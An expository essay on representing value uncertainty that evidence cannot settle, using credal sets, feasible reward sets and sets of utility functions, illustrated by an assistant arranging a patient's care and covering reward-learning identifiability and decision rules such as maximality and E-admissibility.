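# Imprecise probabilities and sets of priors for value uncertainty that evidence cannot settle

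## Uncertainty about what is valuable, and why evidence may not remove it

Value uncertainty is uncertainty about how good or bad outcomes are, rather than about which outcomes will occur. A doctor may know what each treatment would do and still not know which result would be better for the patient. Moral philosophers face this uncertainty when they ask how to act without knowing which view of the good is right, and AI researchers face it when they build systems that have to work out what people want. The standard Bayesian treatment gives each view about value a single probability and revises it as evidence comes in. A rival treatment uses a set of probability distributions, or a set of candidate values with no probabilities. It would be useful mainly when no evidence could distinguish between the competing views. Ordinary Bayesian tools can show how such cases arise.

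A *value hypothesis* is a complete claim about how good each outcome is. In AI work it is usually a candidate *reward function*, which gives every outcome or action a number for how good it is.

### An assistant arranging care

An assistant, perhaps a nurse or a piece of software, is arranging care for a seriously ill patient. It knows what each arrangement would do, but not whether comfort (hypothesis V1) or length of life (V2) is what matters. If p is the probability of V1, the four options score as follows.

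| Option | Score under V1 | Score under V2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: home care | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| B: hospital treatment | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| C: a mixture of the two | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D: home care with poorer support | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 |

An option's *expected value* is the average of its scores, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. At p = 0.7 the options have expected values of 7, 3, 4 and 6, so an assistant that maximises expected value chooses home care. Below p = 0.5 it chooses the hospital.

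These sums assume a common scale, on which ten points under V1 matter as much as ten points under V2. Doubling every score in the V2 column would not change how V2 ranks the options, but the switch from hospital to home care would then occur at p = 2/3 instead of p = 1/2.

### How evidence moves a probability

Bayesians call a degree of belief a *credence*. Someone's credence in a hypothesis before a piece of evidence arrives is the *prior*, and the credence afterwards is the *posterior*. The *likelihood* connects them: it is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem, in the version for several hypotheses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of those products over all the hypotheses. The divisor is the same for V1 and V2, so it drops out of their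 ratio. For any evidence E:

P(V1 | E) / P(V2 | E) = (P(V1) / P(V2)) × (P(E | V1) / P(E | V2))

Suppose what matters is what the patient herself cares about, and she turns down a painful treatment that would have given her a few more months. The assistant thinks this refusal 80% likely under V1 and 20% likely under V2. If it started from even odds, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favor of V1, so p has risen from 0.5 to 0.8.

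Evidence like this also reduces disagreement. Suppose one assistant starts at p = 0.3 and another at p = 0.7. After five independent refusals of the same kind, both are above 0.99. *Essays on Learning and Induction* describes the general result that if two Bayesians agree on which events have probability zero, both are certain that the differences between their priors will "wash out" and their posteriors will merge as shared evidence accumulates.

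### When the odds never move

Now suppose that every observation the assistant could make is exactly as probable under V1 as under V2, whatever it has already observed. The last factor in the formula is then always 1, so no number of observations changes the assistant's probability. The assistant that started at 0.3 is still at 0.3 and sends the patient to hospital, while the one that started at 0.7 is still at 0.7 and keeps her at home. Both updated correctly on the same observations, so their decisions differ only because their priors did.

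Strictly, only the ratio of the credence in V1 to the credence in V2 stays fixed. If there were a third hypothesis, say that independence is what matters, evidence against it would raise the credences in both V1 and V2. If the evidence ruled it out, credences of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5 would become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the ratio of V1 to V2 would still be 7 to 3.

This problem is not specific to Bayesian updating. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that it affects every procedure. If two worlds produce the same records but a different action is right in each, a procedure that uses only the records must choose each action with the same probability in both. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, and more records of the same sort do not help.

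*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the hidden fact is a person's bias. A user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail with unknown chances, and an observer sees only the picks. The biased user perceives a success as a success with fixed probability u and a failure as a success with fixed probability v, so an option that really succeeds with probability μ appears to succeed with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). An unbiased user with the same prior and the same way of choosing would produce the same pattern of picks in a world where the options really did succeed at those rates. The observer's credence that the user is biased therefore stays at its prior, however long the observer watches.

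That proof applies to an observer who only watches. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose a different kind of bias, a confirmation bias that grows as the user becomes more convinced, by intervening to make a favoured option fail several times in a row. A biased user is likely to keep choosing the option after an unbiased user would have given it up. So whether the hypotheses have equal likelihoods can depend on what the observer is able to do. *Unresolvable value uncertainty* is therefore uncertainty between value hypotheses that no evidence available to the decision-maker would remove, though a decision-maker with better access to evidence might be able to resolve it.

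The stuck ratio matters for the choice between A and B, but not for every choice. If A and D were the only options, the assistant could ignore p, because A beats D by one point at every value of p. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this point about AI systems in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Several reward functions may fit even infinite data, but the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the task at hand.

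### Behaviour that fits many values

AI developers mostly infer rewards from what people do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, distinguish two main kinds of data. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations, such as a record of the patient's past decisions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for language models, uses comparisons. People pick the better of two answers, and developers fit a reward function so that the difference between the two rewards predicts their choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability of picking the first answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The probability is 50% when d is 0 and about 73% when d is 1.

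Every such method needs an account of how people's values lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner. A planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, meaning a choice for every situation, and it includes all of the person's good sense, bias and confusion. The observer sees the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward function. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner leads from the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward function is. The patient who refuses treatment may value comfort and be choosing well, or she may value a long life and be too frightened of needles to act on it.

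Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not identify what the person values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the planner and the reward function. Some of the shortest programs describe absurd pairs, such as a person who values nothing and still behaves as observed. Simplicity also cannot separate a reward function from its exact opposite, because flipping the sign of both parts of any sensible pair leaves the behaviour identical and makes the program hardly any longer. For example, a patient who competently seeks comfort becomes one who seeks discomfort and fails every time.

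In Bayesian terms, each pair that fits the policy predicts the behaviour with certainty, so the likelihoods are equal and the ratio of probabilities between any two such pairs stays where the prior set it. To narrow the pairs down further, the observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which cannot come from observing behaviour alone. An example is the assumption that a fear of needles is an obstacle to the patient's values and not one of them.

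The theorem is trivial and secure, but the part of the argument about simplicity is less certain. It depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, and its authors acknowledge that their claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is mostly qualitative. They also point out that people read one another's motives all the time and often agree, and infer from this that people share assumptions of the needed kind. With a few of these assumptions, it might be possible to learn a great deal about what people value from their behaviour.

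Economists had encountered a related problem in the 1990s. In their models, a person's choice depends on their rewards, their beliefs about what will follow, and how heavily they discount the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that, without further restrictions, behaviour does not determine a unique combination of the three. For example, our patient may simply expect the treatment to fail.

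Ratings have the same weakness. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models each rating as a default pull toward one answer plus the true reward gap times the rater's attention to it. If raters pick the first answer 73% of the time, the total is 1. With full attention, that total could come from a reward gap of 1 and no default pull, or from a gap of −3 and a default pull of 4. In the second case, the first answer is much worse than the other. More ratings would measure the total more precisely but could not distinguish between these cases.

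Other data can weaken this link. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference between the bars, while the time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The experiment tested eyesight, so we don't yet know whether timing is as useful for judgments of value.

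### People who go on disagreeing

Suppose the patient can no longer speak, and the assistant asks her two children. The daughter thinks comfort is what matters, and the son thinks length of life is. Both have read the prognosis and expect the same course of illness under each option, so what happens to the patient can't be evidence for one view over the other. One of them may be right. Longer interviews would tell the assistant more exactly what each believes, but not how much weight to give each view. A company that pools ratings from thousands of people has the same difficulty, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the resulting reward as "aggregation-dependent", meaning that it varies with how the developers combine the ratings.

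It is harder to show that a disagreement would survive any amount of information. Some of the closest evidence is about rationality, not value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices conflict with expected-utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. This is a reason to be cautious about calling a dispute permanent because it has lasted so far. But the argument changed their minds without telling them anything new about how the gambles would turn out, and Bayesian updating on observations has no obvious way to represent such a change.

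### Options that one person cannot compare

A single person can also face this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), takes its leading example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. The two do not seem equally good either, because if they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

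The same test works on the patient. She can speak again, knows everything the doctors know, and cannot rank home care against the hospital. The assistant offers a better version of home care, with a daily visit from a friend. She prefers that to plain home care but still cannot rank it against the hospital. Had she been indifferent at the start, she would now prefer home care with the visit to the hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes Mark Kaplan's distinction between indifference, which comes from having determined that two things are equally preferable, and indecision, which comes from having made no such determination.

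Ordinary preference data do not distinguish options a person values equally from options she cannot compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare may pick at random and reverse herself the next time, which makes her look irrational to the system learning from her. If her choices split evenly, the Bradley–Terry formula also gives the two options equal rewards. Asking whether a small improvement to one option would decide her choice could reveal the mistake, but it would not produce a ranking of the original two.

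It is debatable whether this is uncertainty at all. The patient may have nothing left to find out about herself, in which case the uncertainty is in an assistant that requires a complete ranking. Some philosophers object to the example because they think the careers do have a definite ranking, which people don't know and perhaps can't.

### Questions with no correct answer

Counting the hairs on a man's head does not always settle whether he is bald, because "bald" is vague and he may be a borderline case. Several philosophers, including John Broome, think "at least as good as" is vague in the same way. It could then be indeterminate whether home care is at least as good as the hospital, even for someone who knew every fact about both. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness accounts for all the supposed cases of incomparable options, including Raz's careers. Andersson and Hsieh advise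 caution about that conclusion because it depends on a principle about comparatives to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons of value are imprecise, and that the imprecision is in value itself. He held that it is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", rather than vagueness in our concepts or a lack of knowledge.

Either view changes what p could mean. When the patient's behaviour is merely hard to interpret, there is a fact about what she values, and a credence of 0.7 in V1 can be more or less accurate. If it is indeterminate whether comfort or length of life matters more, no such fact exists to make the credence accurate. Philosophers who attribute these cases to ignorance would reply that one of the two hypotheses is still true, and that the assistant is in the same position as someone who cannot read the patient's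 mind.

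## Three kinds of set: priors, rewards and utilities

The standard theory requires the assistant to give comfort (V1) a definite probability, even when nothing it could observe would count for or against V1. At 0.7 it keeps the patient at home, and at 0.3 it sends her to hospital. A set of probabilities would let it keep both numbers and every value between them. Instead of probabilities, some researchers use a set of reward functions, or a set of utility functions that represents one person's incomplete preferences. The three kinds of set come from separate literatures, but a short proof connects them, and all three have a problem with units.

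### Credal sets

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Suppose the assistant's set contains every distribution that gives V1 a probability p between 0.3 and 0.7. An option's *lower expectation* is its smallest expected value across these distributions, and its *upper expectation* is the largest. Expected value is linear in p, so both occur at the endpoints, where p is 0.3 or 0.7.

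| Option | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.7 | Lower and upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: home care | 3 | 7 | 3 and 7 |
| B: hospital treatment | 7 | 3 | 3 and 7 |
| C: a mixture of the two | 4 | 4 | 4 and 4 |
| D: home care with poorer support | 2 | 6 | 2 and 6 |

Seamus Bradley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have precise probabilities. The assistant holds an opinion only where the members are unanimous. They all think home care is better than home care with poorer support, but they disagree about whether home care is better than the hospital, so the assistant has no opinion about that.

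Averaging the members of a set into a single distribution can produce opinions that no member holds. Suppose two doctors agree that two possible complications are independent of each other, but one gives each complication a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3 (the figures are Bradley's). Averaging their probabilities gives 1/2 for each complication and 5/18 for both together, whereas independence would require 1/4 for both. Under the averaged distribution, learning that one complication has occurred therefore raises the probability of the other, which both doctors deny.

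Lower and upper expectations can also be understood as prices. Bruno de Finetti equated a person's credence in a claim with the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. In 1961 C. A. B. Smith allowed the buying and selling prices to differ. An option's lower expectation is then the most a person would pay for it, and its upper expectation is the least they would sell it for.

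The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives three conditions for coherent buying prices. A gamble's price is at least its lowest possible payoff, the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices, and multiplying a gamble's payoffs by a positive number multiplies its price by the same number. Prices meet these conditions exactly when they are the lower expectations of some credal set. For example, a ticket that paid A's score and a ticket that paid B's score would each be worth 3 points to the assistant. Together they pay 10 whichever hypothesis is true, so the pair is worth 10. These prices must be hypothetical, because nobody could settle a bet between V1 and V2 if no evidence distinguishes them.

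### What an interval leaves out

Replacing the set with a single interval for each option is simpler but loses information. Home care (A) and the hospital (B) have the same interval, 3 to 7, which overlaps with the 2 to 6 of home care with poorer support (D). The intervals therefore don't distinguish A from B when each is compared with D. But A beats D by a point on every distribution in the set, while B beats D on some distributions and loses to it on others.

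Giving each hypothesis its own probability interval also loses information. Suppose there is a third hypothesis, V3, that independence is what matters, and the assistant is sure only that V1 is twice as probable as V2 and that V3 has a probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Then V1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and V2 from 0.1 to 0.3. These intervals overlap, so on their own they would allow V2 to be more probable than V1, even though V1 is more probable in every distribution in the set.

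Even with two hypotheses, different sets can have the same interval. One committee might have just two members, at p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, while another also has a member at every point in between. Suppose we add option F, a better mixture of care that scores 6 under both hypotheses. A member at p = 0.5 thinks F is best, because A and B are worth only 5 each. The members at 0.3 and 0.7 each think some other option is worth 7. Comparing options two at a time cannot distinguish these committees, because if the members at both ends prefer one option to another, so does every member in between.

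*Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2009) reports that choices from larger menus can distinguish any two sets of probabilities, whatever their shape. This assumes that a person may choose exactly those options that are best under at least one distribution in their set.

### Badly measured beliefs and indeterminate ones

A person who reports a credence of "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7" may have an exact credence but be unable to say what it is, or may have no exact credence at all. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, called the first kind of credence "imprecise" and the second "indeterminate". Bradley and many others now use "imprecise" for both.

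If the credence is badly measured, each distribution in the set is a guess about the one the person really has, but if it is indeterminate, the person may use any of them to calculate expected values. Better self-knowledge would not remove indeterminacy, which Levi thought could result from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not justify a definite number.

Whether someone has one hidden credence or a spread of credences affects which choices make sense. Levi's example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single credence fits both preferences, because the first requires black to have a probability below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. Someone with one hidden credence who has both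 preferences is making a mistake, but in Levi's view someone whose credence in black is spread from 0 to 2/3 need not be, because each choice is best on some distribution in the set and they need not use the same distribution for both.

The assistant could be in a similar position if, offered only two options at a time, it would choose the mixture of care (C) over home care and also over the hospital. A single credence in V1 would have to be at most 0.4 to explain the first choice and at least 0.6 to explain the second. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, uses bets with this structure and points out that the safe option is never best when all three are available. Here, C is worth only 4, while either home care or the hospital is worth at least 5 at every value of p. An assistant with one credence should therefore reject C in the three-way choice, even if it can't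 identify that credence.

Levi thought it was confused to ask how probable it is that each member of the assistant's set is right. He held that probability judgments are neither true nor false, although it is true or false that a certain doctor gives V1 a probability of 0.7. Putting probabilities on the members would also bring back the single number that the set was meant to avoid. For example, equal weights on 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.5.

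### Reward sets without probabilities

Researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations often use a set with no probabilities in it. This *feasible reward set* contains every reward function that fits the observed behaviour or feedback. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits the definition to Metelli and colleagues. Suppose the patient chooses well and has picked home care from the four options. Her feasible set then contains every reward function that scores home care at least as high as the other three. It includes V1 and a reward function that scores all four options equally, but excludes V2.

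Imperfect demonstrators can still narrow the set of possible rewards if the observer knows enough about how far they fall short. Earlier researchers found that adding imperfect demonstrators to a perfect one could shrink the set further. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and no perfect one.

A short proof shows how feasible reward sets relate to credal sets. For two options X and Y, let d(r) be X's score minus Y's score under reward function r.

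- If X beats Y on every reward function in the set, d(r) is always positive. Any probability-weighted average of positive numbers is positive, so X has the higher expected value on every distribution over the set.
- For each reward function r, one of those distributions puts all its weight on r. So if X has the higher expected value on every distribution, it also has the higher score on every reward function.

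X therefore beats Y on every reward function exactly when it beats Y on every distribution over those functions. A credal set that contains every distribution over the hypotheses is called a *vacuous set*. The *maximality* rule permits an option unless some other option has higher expected value on every distribution in the set. Under this rule, a bare reward set permits the same options as a vacuous credal set over its reward functions. If the assistant's reward set contains only V1 and V2, the assistant may choose A, B or C, but not D.

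Without probabilities, the assistant therefore treats V1 the same whether its probability is 99.9% or 50%. A reward set alone also cannot express that V1's probability lies in a narrow range. If the assistant had reason to narrow its credal set to between 0.45 and 0.55, home care and the hospital would each always be worth at least 4.5, and maximality would exclude C as well.

The match also depends on the decision rule. *E-admissibility* permits an option only if it has the highest expected value on at least one distribution in the set. With a vacuous set, it permits F, the better mixture, because F is best at p = 0.5. Neither V1 nor V2 ranks F first, so looking only for options that are best under some reward function in the set would miss it.

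### Incomplete preferences

Economists and statisticians usually start from a person's preferences and look for a *utility function*, a way of scoring outcomes that reproduces those preferences. The standard theory assumes that, given any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Without that assumption, one utility function is not enough, because it always scores one option higher or both the same. A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. The person counts X as at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, credits this approach to Robert Aumann and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok.

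Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, build such a set from a person's partial ranking of outcomes and her partial ranking of improvements by size. The set contains every utility function that fits both rankings. The patient might say that a friend's daily visit would improve home care, and that a private room would be a bigger improvement to the hospital. Her answers rule out many utility functions but leave home care and the hospital unranked.

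That visit also showed that the patient was not indifferent between home care and the hospital, since it improved home care without making her prefer it. Ruth Chang's article *Hard Choices* calls this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument.

A credal set produces the same pattern. Home care (A) is one point better than home care with poorer support (D) under both hypotheses, but when p ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the assistant cannot rank either of them against the hospital. The wider the set, the larger the improvement needed to rank home care above the hospital. Home care would need more than 4 extra points to beat the hospital on every distribution in this set, and more than 10 if the set were vacuous. With a single credence of 0.5, any improvement would be enough.

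The test therefore detects a gap in a ranking without identifying its cause. The assistant's gap could come from not knowing which value hypothesis is true. Chang doubts that ignorance explains every such case. People are normally the authority on whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to them at a given moment, yet they may be unable to rank the two, even after whipped cream is added to the pie. Chang concludes that the desserts are comparable, but by a fourth relation, *parity*, which differs from better, worse and equally good. A set of utility functions does not distinguish parity from incomparability, since the functions disagree about the ranking in either case.

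### Levi on unresolved conflict

Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) argues that people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict between their values. It rejects the assumption, made in many accounts of such conflicts, that a person has a single underlying ranking that balances the values. Levi treats moral principles, professional duties, loyalties and personal projects as constraints on how a person may rank the options, and these constraints seldom leave only one ranking. In the chapter "Value Structures", he imagines Jones, who owes Smith money. Jones's commitment to repaying his debts requires him to rank paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying, but it does not rank cash against cheque or make them equal.

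Levi represented what remains by a set of permissible utility functions, which had to include every weighted average of its members. If the assistant accepts comfort and length of life as values but has not settled how to trade them off, V1's scores, V2's scores and all the weighted averages of the two are permissible. An option is admissible if it is best on at least one permissible function. A person may then apply further tests, such as avoiding the worst outcomes, to choose among the admissible options.

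The weight on V1 in Levi's set runs from 0 to 1, as it does in a vacuous credal set, but it has a different meaning. A weight of 0.7 in a credal set is a degree of belief that comfort is what matters, while in Levi's set it is one acceptable rate of compromise between two things that both matter. His account suits a patient who cannot rank her own options, or a question about value that has no correct answer. It is less suitable when the assistant is trying to work out what an unconscious patient wanted, because one of the hypotheses may then be true.

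### Probabilities and utilities in pairs

A person's probabilities and utilities are often both unsettled. Levi allowed any permissible probability to combine with any permissible utility function. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) uses a set of probability–utility pairs, which need not include every combination.

The choice between these approaches matters most for groups. Suppose a patient's two children disagree about how likely an operation is to succeed and how good success would be. Both value home care at 2 and a failed operation at 0.

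| Whose judgments | Probability of success | Value of success | Expected value of the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son's | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Daughter's | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Daughter's probability, son's values | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

Both children prefer home care, but averaging their probabilities and their values separately would favour the operation, and so would combining the daughter's optimism with the son's values. Levi's approach would therefore permit the operation.

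Two people may have different probabilities and different utilities but still rank at least one pair of outcomes in the same order. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 1989 that, in this case, the only probability–utility pairs that respect every strict preference the two people share are their own, so no compromise between them does.

The case for using a set of probability-utility pairs is weaker for a single person. If the assistant estimates the chance of success from medical records and the value of success from interviews, it may have no reason to exclude any combination of the two. Nau says that separate sets lack a compelling basis in axioms but arise naturally when people assess probabilities and utilities independently.

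The theorem also creates a mathematical problem, because the usual proofs need a set that contains all the averages of its members, and the set for the son and daughter consists of two isolated points. Seidenfeld and colleagues use a different proof, which drops completeness and keeps three conditions on strict preference. It must be transitive, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not change which is preferred, and preferences must still hold when limits are taken in a suitable way. These conditions yield a set of functions that score whole gambles. Two more axioms are needed to split each function into a probability and a utility that hardly varies with the state of the world.

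Nau warns that such a split is partly arbitrary. Choices depend on the probability of a state multiplied by the scale of the utilities in that state, so increasing the scale has the same effect as raising the probability. The same is true when the states are value hypotheses.

### The problem of common units

The care example depends on a common scale for V1 and V2, and a credal set does not remove that dependence. Suppose all of V2's scores should have been ten times as large, so that it gives the hospital 100. An option that scored s₁ under V1 and s₂ under V2 on the old scale now has an expected value of p·s₁ + 10(1 − p)·s₂. Dividing every option's total by p + 10(1 − p) does not change which is larger, and it gives an ordinary average on the old scale in which V1 has the weight

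p / (p + 10(1 − p))

This is about 0.04 when p is 0.3 and about 0.19 when p is 0.7, so the credal set [0.3, 0.7] acts like about [0.04, 0.19] on the old scale. The hospital is best throughout that range, so maximality now permits only B, whereas before it permitted A, B and C. The change of units settled the decision, even though the assistant took care not to claim too much about p.

A vacuous set avoids this result. As p runs from 0 to 1, the adjusted weight does too, so rescaling only relabels the distributions. Maximality still permits A, B and C, and E-admissibility still permits A and B. However, with a vacuous set the assistant can say nothing about how probable V1 is. Rescaling can also still change the choice under rules that compare the size of a loss under V1 with that of a loss under V2, such as minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the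 best option is smallest.

A narrower credal set needs a common scale to have a definite meaning for choice. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr surveys several proposals for finding one. Jacob Ross's proposal is to find two outcomes whose difference in value the competing views agree on, and use that difference as the unit. This could work if V1 and V2 both gave some weight to comfort, but not if V1 counted only comfort and V2 only length of life.

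Ted Lockhart proposes giving every view the same maximum and minimum score in each decision. That removes the effect of multiplying V2's scores by ten, but it makes the scale depend on which options are available. With all four original options, the assistant would switch from the hospital to home care at p = 10/21, or about 0.476. Without D, the worse form of home care, it would switch at 0.5. So at p = 0.49, the assistant would choose home care over the hospital only because D was also available.

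### Carr's imprecise choiceworthiness

Carr uses "choiceworthiness" as a general term for utility or value, and proposes that it can be imprecise. A moral view may give an option a range of values without implying that one exact value is correct but unknown. Carr compares this to the latitude of Chile, which is best given as a range from 17° to 56° south. A set of scoring functions represents the view, and any change of scale must apply to all of them together to preserve the relations between them.

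The same method can represent two exact views with no exact exchange rate between them. Suppose one point under V2 is worth between half a point and two points under V1, and no more definite rate is true. The assistant keeps a scoring function for every rate in that range. Even if its credence in V1 is exactly 0.5, it acts as if it had a credal set for V1 from 1/3 to 2/3 on the original scale. If its credence also ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the combined range is about 0.18 to 0.82. Using a range of rates is less arbitrary than choosing a single rate and more informative than a vacuous set, though the assistant must still justify the two ends of the range.

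Carr assumes that the problem of common units has a solution, and focuses mainly on how to handle moral views that may not assign exact values. Some may only rank the options. Carr finds a purely ordinal view hard to believe, because it could rank donating $5,000 above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but could not represent the bombing as *much* worse. A more plausible view would capture that large difference without assigning exact numbers.

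If the assistant is uncertain between two imprecise views, it has to decide how to combine their scoring functions. In Carr's example, the views are equally probable and each has two functions. To calculate expected values for two acts, X and Y, the assistant must pair each function from one view with a function from the other.

| Way of pairing the functions | Expected values of X | Expected values of Y |
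|---|---|---|
| One way | 4.5 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| The other way | 2.5 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Under one pairing, each act is best on one of the combined functions, so E-admissibility permits both. Under the other, X is best on both functions, so E-admissibility rules out Y. The two moral views don't seem to determine which pairing is right.

The assistant could include every possible pairing, but this can erase comparisons that do hold. Suppose two views give self-realisation the same value, and one of them also values happiness. However imprecise that shared value is, the view that also values happiness should give a higher score than the other does to an act that produces both, but some of the pairings reverse this order. Using only the top and bottom of each range is no better, because options with identical ranges can differ in how they compare with a third, as home care and the hospital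 did.

Carr's preferred solution is to stop assigning credences to whole moral theories. The assistant would instead consider more local hypotheses, such as that home care is acceptable but not admirable, or that its value is indeterminate but definitely below that level. It would define the scores for these hypotheses in relation to one another, so it would not have to match the functions of separate theories. It would still have to decide how confident to be in each hypothesis, and it may have little basis for doing so if it has no idea how a gain in comfort compares with a gain in length of life.

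## Rules for choosing with a set

With a single credence in V1, the assistant could choose whichever option had the highest expected value. When its credence runs from 0.3 to 0.7, home care (A) has the highest expected value under some distributions in the set and the hospital (B) under others. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases. Each rule specifies which of the available options the assistant may choose, and each amounts to maximising expected value if the set contains only one distribution. The rules differ mainly in how they treat compromises such as C, the mixture of care that scores 4 under both hypotheses.

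### Five rules applied to the care example

Let Eₚ(X) be the expected value of option X when V1 has probability p, and let L(X) and U(X) be X's lower and upper expectations. The *regret* of X at p is how far Eₚ(X) falls below the expected value of the best option at p. In the table, Y stands for any other option on the menu.

| Rule | Permits X if | Options permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | no Y has L(Y) > U(X) | A, B, C, D |
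| Maximality | no Y has Eₚ(Y) > Eₚ(X) at every p in the set | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility | at some p in the set, no Y has Eₚ(Y) > Eₚ(X) | A, B |
| Γ-maximin | no Y has L(Y) > L(X) | C |
| Minimax regret | no Y has a smaller maximum regret | C |

*Interval dominance* excludes an option only if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. In the care example, the highest lower expectation is C's 4, and no option has an upper expectation below 4, so the rule excludes nothing. Henry Kyburg proposed a much stricter rule, which Bradley discusses in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*. It permits an option only if its lower expectation is at least as high as every other option's upper expectation. No option in the example meets this condition, so the rule is little help to someone who has to act.

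*Maximality* excludes D, the poorer form of home care, because A beats it by a point at every p. It keeps C because C beats A when p is below 0.4 and B when p is above 0.6. The name comes from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, and Peter Walley became the main advocate of using the rule with imprecise probabilities.

*E-admissibility* also excludes C, because C is not best at any p. Isaac Levi introduced the rule in 1974, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities*. The statisticians I. J. Good and Leonard Savage had earlier versions, and Savage used his for group decisions.

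*Γ-maximin* chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. Here that is C, at 4, compared with 3 for A and B and 2 for D. The name comes from the Greek letter statisticians often use for a set of distributions. Economists usually trace the rule to a 1989 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. With a vacuous set, it becomes Abraham Wald's older maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible score.

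*Minimax regret* comes from Savage. The hospital is best at p = 0.3 and home care is best at p = 0.7, each with an expected value of 7. An option's regret is always largest at one end of the range, so those two points are enough to calculate its maximum regret, which is 4 for A and B, 3 for C and 5 for D.

Options that a rule permits need not be equally good. Bradley argues that under severe uncertainty, rationality may only be able to rule some options out. A person still has to pick one of the rest, and reason neither requires nor forbids that choice.

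### Comparing options two at a time

Maximality and E-admissibility treat C differently because they put "some" and "every" in a different order. Maximality requires that, for every rival, there is some distribution on which C does at least as well as that rival. The distributions for A and B can be different, such as p = 0.35 and p = 0.65. E-admissibility requires that there is some single distribution on which C does at least as well as every rival.

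*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a rule that lies between the two. An option is admissible if, for each rival, some distribution in the set makes it at least as good as that rival, and the distributions chosen for different rivals are no further apart than a set limit. C is at least as good as A only when p is at most 0.4, and at least as good as B only when p is at least 0.6. If we measure distance by the change in p, C is therefore admissible when the limit is 0.2 or more. A limit of zero gives E-admissibility.

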